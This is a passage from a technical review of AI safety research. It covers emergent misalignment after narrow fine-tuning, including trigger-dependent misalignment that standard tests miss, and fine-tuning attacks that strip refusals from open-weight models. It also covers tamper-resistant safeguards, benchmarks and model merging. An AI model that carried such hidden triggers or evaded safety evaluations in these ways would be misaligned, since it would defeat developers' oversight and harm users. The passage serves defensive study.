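*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice led to misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with at most 0.4% for good advice on the same subject. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced a rate of 62%, while features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most had almost no effect. However, only a fifth of the features selected as promising could induce misalignment.

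Steering shows that a direction can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through it. Nadaf tested this more directly by removing a persona subspace during training. To find it, he had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and compared the activations. With an orthonormal basis of that subspace as the columns of $U$, the removal is

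$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Removing the persona subspace reduced misalignment after fine-tuning from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Injecting the persona subspace into the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so misalignment may have fallen for that reason and not just because the behaviour was kept from spreading to other subjects.

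It is still not obvious why a model fine-tuned on bad code doesn't learn only to write bad code. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow task alone if training includes a KL-divergence penalty. Without that penalty, training favours general misalignment, which reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts led to more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model prompted to act evil showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The misalignment directions differed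 between datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

This is good evidence against a single evil direction that explains every case. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features, with insecure code the most distinctive. Both accounts attribute the spread to structure already in the model before fine-tuning, but they differ on how much of that structure the datasets share.

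### Replications and model size

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They compared how versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure-code training in both training runs. Both models have more than 200 billion weights, and the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67 across all the models. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, insecure code affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o and barely affected GPT-4o-mini.

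Insecure code seems to be a fairly weak trigger for broad misalignment, though. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned every model that Vetter and colleagues tested, including one with only seven billion parameters, so model size may matter much less with this kind of data.

The broadest comparison so far also finds no clear effect of size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate goes from $r$ to $r'$, their score is the share of the possible increase that occurred:

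$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than the larger Qwen3-32B. Each combination had only one training run. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on general ability tests, so part of its score may reflect damage to the model. The LoRA adapters left an important part of 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers untouched, so its near-zero score may not mean that it is inherently resistant. Another training method might affect it more.

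As of late 2026, many teams have reproduced the effect, but nobody can predict its size well from the model alone, partly because of problems with measurement. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that vague concepts and fragile datasets have led researchers to read too much into model behaviour.

### Preventing and reversing the change

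Stopping training early may prevent much of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein examined seven training runs that ended in misalignment. In five of them, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the final coding skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful, because their Qwen model's coding skill kept improving after misalignment had begun. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong case of one improving alignment without raising training loss. These findings are compatible if a model can already perform the task well while its loss is still falling. Early stopping would then help developers who need good task performance but can accept a higher training loss.

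Further fine-tuning can reverse broad misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on the same amount of good health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so its broad misalignment had faded faster than its tendency to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels even after longer training.

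Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a possible flaw in evidence of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and misalignment dropped sharply after just 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared. They studied only one model, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but a fair test of reversal should match the style of the good and bad data.

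Reversal can also be incomplete in ways that the usual test questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the unmodified model.

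Mixing insecure code with harmless conversation in a single training run hid much more of the misalignment. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to plain questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were with the Python prompt.

### What safety tests can miss

A developer who tested only the trained task would learn that the model writes insecure code, but not that it also recommends violence. Refusal tests can miss the change too. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal when they tested their misaligned models on StrongReject, the set of harmful requests described earlier. Emergent misalignment mostly appears in answers to harmless questions, which refusal tests don't score.

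Even the eight standard questions can miss harmful changes. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet their average discrimination score rose by 0.18 on the scale above. The questions can also miss misalignment that depends on a trigger they don't contain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, compared with none to a user bored on a road trip.

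A safety guarantee for "fine-tuning on code" would be too broad, because the secure and insecure datasets contain the same requests. Inspecting the answers alone would not be enough either, since the educational dataset has the same answers as the insecure one. A developer needs to test the resulting model on unrelated subjects, for several kinds of harm, and with prompts that resemble the training data. Comparing it with a model trained on harmless answers to the same requests helps separate the effect of bad data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

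Looking inside the model may reveal misalignment earlier than testing its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a related method that uses directions for particular character traits to flag individual training examples likely to shift a model's persona. But if misalignment directions differ between datasets as much as Li and colleagues found, a monitor built using bad medical advice could miss misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

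## Safeguards designed to survive further training

Most of the precautions and repairs described so far depend on whoever fine-tunes the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can't rely on that person's help and so has to build in any protection before release. Researchers have tried two main strategies. One is to train the model so that later training doesn't easily undo its safety. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that later training has little to bring back.

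### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR adapts meta-learning, which evaluates a model's weights by how the model performs after further training. Researchers usually use meta-learning to find weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to find weights from which the model learns harmful tasks slowly.

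The optimisation has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker $a$ fine-tunes a copy of the model and produces new weights $a(w)$. At the outer level, the developer adjusts the original weights $w$ so that the copy stays safe after the attack:

$$\min_w\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(w))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

The first loss is high when the attacked copy is unsafe. The second keeps the model's predictions and internal activations on harmless text close to what they were.

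The outer level requires the gradient of the first loss with respect to $w$. But $a(w)$ comes from 64 training steps, and differentiating through all of them is impractical. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift, $a(w) = w + \delta$, so the developer computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times for hazardous knowledge.

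The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. Training simply to raise the attacker's loss made it shoot up for the first few steps, but it then fell quickly. Training the attacked copy to make uncertain, spread-out predictions on hazardous text worked better, and eventually held the attacker back through all 64 steps.

The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method (training meant to remove particular knowledge). The hazardous-knowledge scores come from the WMDP benchmark, where random guessing gives 25%.

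| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

RMU had lowered the biology score to 31.2%, but the attacks reversed nearly all of that reduction. TAR resisted the attacks much better, even though most of them ran far longer than the 64 steps simulated during its training. But TAR also lowered the general knowledge score by about ten points, and it was less reliable against attacks that differed from the simulated ones.

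TAR protected refusals much less. After tampering, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, so most refusals disappeared in both models.

Later tests of TAR were also less favourable. Two outside evaluations cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models noticeably less fluent. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its own comparisons because training it was delicate and took a lot of compute.

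### Leaving the knowledge out

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that safety training often works as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. This may explain these failures, since further training would only have to remove the wrapper. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned the dangerous material would be harder to corrupt.

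The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, pass without review. The second stage uses a small classifier to identify which of the remaining documents are actually about hazardous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

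They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they screened the first 500 billion tokens with the word list alone and removed every document it flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents, many of them harmless. For one version, they applied the classifier to the last 50 billion tokens, which let some of the harmless science back in.

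A model can do well on the biology part of WMDP without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version, with no visible loss of ability outside biology.

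The filtered models showed substantial resistance to learning the missing material, through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. Stability under benign fine-tuning matters because most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to make it dangerous.

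The main weakness of filtering is that models can still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage in the prompt.

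O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. This limits how much danger the model adds, though probably less for a stronger model that can combine many sources and explain them to a novice.

Filtering also protects only by keeping knowledge out of a model, so it can't preserve refusals in general or prevent the broad misalignment described in the previous section. Casper and colleagues add that filtering doesn't seem to build durable safeguards for niche topics within a science. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

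Finding the right text to remove is difficult too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that harmful passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so deleting whole documents wastes good data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses methods that steer hazardous knowledge into a designated set of weights, which the developer can then delete. It cites evidence that these methods can work even when only half of the harmful examples are labeled as harmful.

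### Comparing defences on equal terms

Most teams choose the attacks and measures they use to test their own defence, so published results are hard to compare. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

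TamperBench applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Five of these are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had already hardened, including one with TAR. For each pair of model and attack, the benchmark tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result, as long as the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. In the notation used earlier, with $h$ for harmfulness and $u$ for general ability, the worst case is

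$$H(w) = \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \{\,h(T(w)) \ :\ u(T(w)) \ge 0.9\,u(w)\,\}$$

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74.

The limit on lost ability keeps the benchmark from counting broken models as dangerous. Without the limit, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful were ones that cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may agree to every request but give little useful help.

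A defence can also reduce a model's ability before any attack takes place. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five hardened versions. But the TAR version scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The harmfulness score is higher for specific, convincing text, so TAR's improvement may partly reflect reduced ability.

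How well a defence appears to work also depends on which attacks are tested. A defence called CRL reduced average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst case was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. CRL could be reasonable for a company worried about accidental damage from its own fine-tuning, but it would give almost no protection against deliberate misuse. Averages over attacks, such as the TAR figures in the table above, are also a poor measure of protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

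Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. Most of their models had eight billion weights or fewer, but in early tests two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as vulnerable. Hossain and colleagues didn't test data filtering, so their results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

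### Who chooses the number of steps

A developer has to settle on the weights before release. Whoever modifies the model decides afterwards how long to train it, and can keep going if the first attempt fails. Let $T_N$ be $N$ steps of some kind of training. A lasting safeguard would need weights that keep the safety property $P$ for every $N$:

$$\exists w\ \forall N:\ P(T_N(w))$$

Training against simulated attacks aims for something weaker. The developer picks a number of steps and looks for weights that withstand it. Even if this worked for every number the developer might pick, it would establish only

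$$\forall N\ \exists w:\ P(T_N(w))$$

Here the weights can differ for each number of training steps $N$, but a developer releases only one set. A test with $N$ steps therefore doesn't establish that the same weights would survive $2N$ steps. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Few Steps Further* that resistance at one training budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. They acknowledge that their own longest runs are also finite.

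In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a defence's success against a weak attack was a poor guide to its success against a strong one. They tuned two defences against an attack of at most 64 steps, and in the best case the harmfulness score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82. The stronger attack also used a larger share of harmful data, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

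Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a more useful goal is to make undoing it expensive. For a given type of training, the relevant quantity is the smallest number of steps at which the property fails:

$$N^*(w) = \min\{N : P(T_N(w))\ \text{is false}\}$$

If a model passes a test at every length up to $N$ steps, then $N^*(w)$ is greater than $N$ for that type of training. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that a safeguard doesn't need to withstand training that costs more than a large fraction of the original pretraining, because someone prepared to spend that much could train an unsafe model from scratch.

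Even the strongest result so far covers only a small part of that range. The 305 million tokens used to attack the filtered models are less than 0.06% of the number used to train them, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The models may well withstand much longer attacks, but these tests can't show how long.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to acquire knowledge that was suppressed during pretraining. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained the model, throughout pretraining, to predict such text badly. A model with one billion weights then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. This ratio is easier to interpret than a statement that a model "resisted" fine-tuning, although it applies to medical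 knowledge in a small model.

### Making refusals less sensitive to small changes

A more modest goal is to protect refusals against small changes to the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, define a robustness gap as the average increase in the safety loss $f$ when random noise $v$, scaled by $\rho$, shifts the weights:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(w) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[f(w+\rho v)\big] - f(w)$$

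Ordinary safety training lowers $f$ at one point and ignores the surrounding weights. Liu and colleagues follow it with a short round of zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at two nearby points:

$$g = \frac{f(w+\beta v) - f(w-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Because each estimate uses shifted weights, the method in effect minimises the average loss over a neighbourhood of $w$. Under standard smoothness assumptions, if ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient of $f$ is zero, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step provably reduces the expected gap.

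The measured gains are small. With both the weights and the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct stored in four bits, the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests was 25.7%. A hundred steps of ordinary safety training reduced this to 14.7%, and the zeroth-order steps that followed reduced it to 12.3%. Most of the benefit came from the ordinary training. The zeroth-order steps also seemed to help in their own right, since ten of them worked better than ten more ordinary steps, and they added only about 13% to the training time.

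Liu and colleagues tested random noise and rounding, but not further training, and there is a reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over. For small $\rho$, the gap is approximately

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(w) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 f(w)$$

This adds up the loss's curvature over all directions. Guo and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on a few directions, and fine-tuning can move the weights a long way along exactly those. A model could have a small average gap and still be fragile there. (Rounding is a separate concern for hazardous knowledge, because it can bring back what unlearning had suppressed.)

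### Testing the worst derivative before release

A developer that can't guarantee that refusals will survive can test how dangerous the model would be without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reported little sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers tested this rigorously.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

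This changes the safety property in question. With $C$ as a measure of dangerous capability and $c$ as the level that the developer considers unacceptable, the aim is to show that

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}} C(T(w)) < c$$

If this holds, every derivative in the class stays below the limit, even if it no longer refuses anything. The team assumed that refusals would disappear, and found that training could reduce them almost to zero without harming the model's general ability.

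The threshold $c$ was OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as the main reference. The fine-tuned gpt-oss improved substantially in biology but scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it was one point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

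Fine-tuning gpt-oss made little difference to its cybersecurity performance. It stayed below o3, and no other method of improving it added more than four percentage points. Without hints, neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

The study's results also contrast with those of *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way. Halving a model's exposure to a subject may do very little compared with removing nearly all of it.

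A fine-tuning experiment can only give a lower bound on the maximum in the formula, because someone else may find a better method. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings in their own attempt, including small training sets, simple tools and not trying to add the filtered documents back. Their comparison with o3 helps only if the remaining gap is larger than any improvement they missed. The released weights stay available as fine-tuning methods and data improve, so an estimate from 2025 becomes less reliable over time.

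OpenAI also considered marginal risk, meaning how much gpt-oss would add to what other open-weight models could already do. On most biology tests, an existing model scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss did before the extra fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version generally scored somewhat higher, but OpenAI hadn't given the other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates its lead. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

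## Merging two models trained for different safety tasks

People usually merge two or more models to keep the strengths of each. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether this works when the strengths are safety behaviours. They gave two copies of a small model different safety training and then merged them.

### A grader and a refuser

Both copies began as Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model from Google with one billion weights. One copy, the grader, learned to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a scale from 0 to 3. It trained on about 9,000 examples from CARES, a benchmark that includes direct requests and disguised and role-play versions of them. The other copy, the refuser, learned to decline harmful requests written to trick a model into answering. It trained on about 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. Both used the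 same learning rate and number of passes through the data.

The grader rated 77.0% of medical prompts correctly but refused only 0.8% of adversarial requests, compared with 28.7% for the original model. The grader may have replied to many of these requests with a grade, which is not a refusal but doesn't help an attacker either. The refuser declined 88.0% of adversarial requests but rated only 0.8% of medical prompts correctly.

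### Four ways to combine the weights

Choudhary and colleagues merged the two copies using four methods from *mergekit*, Arcee AI's free toolkit for merging models, and gave the copies equal weight each time.

Linear averaging takes the midpoint of the two models' weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which is the same as adding half of each task vector to the shared starting weights $w_0$.

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. With $\Omega$ as the angle between them and $t$ as the fraction of the way along,

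$$w = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,w_1 + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,w_2$$

At the halfway point, both coefficients equal $1/(2\cos(\Omega/2))$, which is almost exactly one half when the angle is small. In this experiment, the fine-tuned weights in every layer were within one degree of the original weights, and mergekit switches to linear averaging when weights are this close. SLERP and linear averaging were therefore effectively the same method here.

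TIES works on the task vectors and tries to stop them from cancelling each other out. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. For each individual weight $j$, it then adds up the trimmed changes $\hat\tau_{ij}$ from all the models and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes that have this sign:

$$\gamma_j = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i \hat\tau_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_j = w_{0,j} + \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}\{\hat\tau_{ij} : \mathrm{sgn}(\hat\tau_{ij}) = \gamma_j\}$$

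DARE-TIES replaces the trimming step in TIES with random deletion. It drops each weight change with probability $p$ and divides the rest by $1-p$, which keeps each change's expected value the same. It then resolves sign conflicts as TIES does.

Suppose the refuser raised a weight by 0.4 and the grader lowered it by 0.1. Linear averaging raises it by 0.15. If both changes survive trimming, TIES discards the grader's change because the total is positive, and raises the weight by the full 0.4 (with $\lambda = 1$). DARE-TIES with $p = 0.5$ raises it by 0.8 half the time, lowers it by 0.2 a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. When two changes conflict, TIES therefore always favours the larger one, while DARE-TIES sometimes applies the smaller one instead.

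### What survived

| Model | Medical prompts graded correctly | Adversarial requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge kept most of the refuser's refusals and lost most of the grader's accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting the recognition of harm, but the grading scores don't fully establish that. Random guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, and all four merges did much worse. Scores this low suggest that the merged models often gave no grade, perhaps because they refused the prompt or tried to answer it. Merging may have weakened their tendency to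 reply with a grade without removing their ability to recognize harm. Comparing the probabilities that a merged model assigns to the four grades would help to test this.

The merged models could still roughly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The linear merge, for example, refused 81.1% of adversarial requests but only 19.0% of harmless ones.

### Why refusal won

An obvious suspicion is that the two kinds of training pushed the weights in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues checked this with the cosine similarity of the task vectors:

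$$\cos(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \frac{\tau_1\cdot\tau_2}{\|\tau_1\|\,\|\tau_2\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the two task vectors was 0.011, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite changes) to 1 (changes in the same direction), so the vectors were almost perpendicular. The two models' changes did not strongly oppose each other overall, though many individual weights changed in opposite directions.

The task vectors differed much more in size. In each layer, the refuser's was about four to five times as long as the grader's, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35. When the two models disagreed about the sign of a change, the refuser's sign won 73.5% of the time. This is a good explanation for the results with TIES, which favours large changes by design.

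The size of the refuser's task vector explains less about linear averaging, which adds half of the grader's task vector however large the refuser's is. Either half of the grader's task vector is too little to produce grades, or the refuser's task vector interferes with it. Averaging the grader with the original model would help decide between these explanations, because the merged model would contain half of the grader's task vector and no refusal training. No such merge was reported.

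Choudhary and colleagues tried to separate the effect of update size from that of the amount of data. They retrained the refuser on 9,000 examples, as many as the grader had, and repeated all four merges. The share of weights that refusal training moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. Grading still didn't recover in three of the merges, where accuracy was 10.5% for linear averaging and SLERP and 0.4% for TIES. Unequal dataset sizes are therefore not enough to explain the loss of grading under these methods.

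DARE-TIES had earlier preserved refusal better than grading, but this time it did the opposite. Its grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, the best of any merge but still below random guessing, and its refusal rate fell from 85.3% to 29.2%. The merge behaved much like the original model with a little grading ability added, refusing about as often and answering about as many harmless requests (92.4%).

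The reversal supports the idea that the size of an update affects which behaviour survives. But the smaller dataset also made the refuser less effective, with a refusal rate of 77.0% before merging, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a smaller update from that of weaker refusal training. A cleaner test, which Choudhary and colleagues leave for future work, would keep the two original fine-tuned models and rescale their task vectors to the same length before merging. They also used only equal weights, and giving the grader more weight might have kept more of both behaviours.

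Counting the parts of the grader that survive in a merged model is also an incomplete test of whether the model can still grade. Gemma-3-1B-IT has 104 attention heads, units that pass information between positions in the text. The grader needed 76 of them for its task, and 49% to 65% of those were still in use after merging, but no merge made from the full-data refuser exceeded 12.9% accuracy. The merged models still relied on these heads, but the heads' altered weights rarely produced correct grades.

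### Safe weights can have an unsafe average

Averaging the weights of two safe models can produce an unsafe one, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, $a$ and $b$. Its refusal score is the product $ab$, and it counts as safe if the score is at least 1. Two models with weights $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, -2)$ both score 2, but their average, $(0.5, -0.5)$, scores −0.25 and is unsafe.

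The parents in this example produce the same behaviour with opposite signs. Reversing both signs in $(-1, -2)$ gives $(1, 2)$, which still scores 2, and averaging that with $(2, 1)$ gives $(1.5, 1.5)$, which scores 2.25. The original merge fails because the two models represent the same behaviour in mismatched ways, which starting from a common ancestor usually prevents.

Song and Zheng give a bound that expresses the value of a common ancestor. For a loss $f$ whose curvature is never more than $K$ in any direction,

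$$f\Big(\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{f(w_1)+f(w_2)}{2} \le \frac{K}{8}\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2$$

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to stay close together, which makes the right-hand side smaller. In the example, suppose the loss is $-ab$, so that $K = 1$. The squared distance between the parents is 18, so the bound allows a rise of 2.25. Averaging raises the loss by exactly that much, from −2 to 0.25. For a real language model, nobody knows a useful value of $K$ for refusal. The bound also applies to a smooth loss, not to the share of requests a model refuses.

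Merging can also fail when the models share a common ancestor and their task vectors are perpendicular. Suppose the original model has weights $(2, 2)$ and scores 4. Training on one task lowers $a$ to 0.5, and training on another lowers $b$ to 0.5. Each fine-tuned model scores 1, so both are safe, and their task vectors $(-1.5, 0)$ and $(0, -1.5)$ have a cosine similarity of zero. Adding both task vectors in full gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which scores only 0.25, although averaging the models is safe in this example, with a score of about 1.56. Each change was safe only while the other layer's weight stayed large. This is a simple case of feature interaction, in which one part of a system changes how another behaves. A near-zero cosine like the one Choudhary and colleagues measured therefore can't establish that two updates won't interfere with each other.

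### Evidence from ordinary merges

Such failures are possible but not necessarily common. The best-known warning is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), which found that popular merging methods can pass on misalignment along with useful skills. A single misaligned model can make the merged model unsafe even when the others are aligned. They addressed this by generating safety examples and using them when optimising the merge, which requires new work for each combination of models.

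The results are better when the parents are aligned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, merged pairs of ordinary models from three families and sent them 520 harmful requests:

| Family | Harmful answers, each parent | Harmful answers, merge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% and 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% and 21.9% | 24.0% |

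The Llama 3 merge was slightly less safe than either parent, but it differed from the worse parent by about six responses. Researchers have also deliberately built models that pass safety tests separately but fail them once merged, so a merged model needs its own safety test even when both parents pass.

In the largest controlled comparison, *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges by adding a single task vector to one of three chat models, using four methods and five strengths. Some task vectors came from training on mathematics, and others came from public models whose refusals had been removed. An answer to a harmful request counted as a successful attack only if two judges agreed.

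Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B answered 20% of 400 harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B answered 17%. Adding the mathematics skill lowered both rates at every strength, to as low as 9% and 7%. Most of this apparent improvement came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so it is better evidence that the merge did no harm than that it improved safety. Adding the task vectors from models without refusals raised the rates to as high as 61% and 54%.

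Before merging, Mistral-7B had much weaker refusals and answered 48% of the requests. Adding either kind of task vector raised that rate to between 51% and 65%. Merging in a harmless skill therefore seems more likely to damage safety when the model's refusals are already weak, but three models are too few to establish a general rule.

The choice of merging method hardly mattered in this study, with differences of at most 3.5 percentage points. Each merge by Ma and colleagues used only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve. Their result is therefore compatible with that for the grader and refuser, where TIES removed nearly all of the grading that linear averaging had kept. It is weak evidence of how the methods compare when two fine-tuned models are merged.

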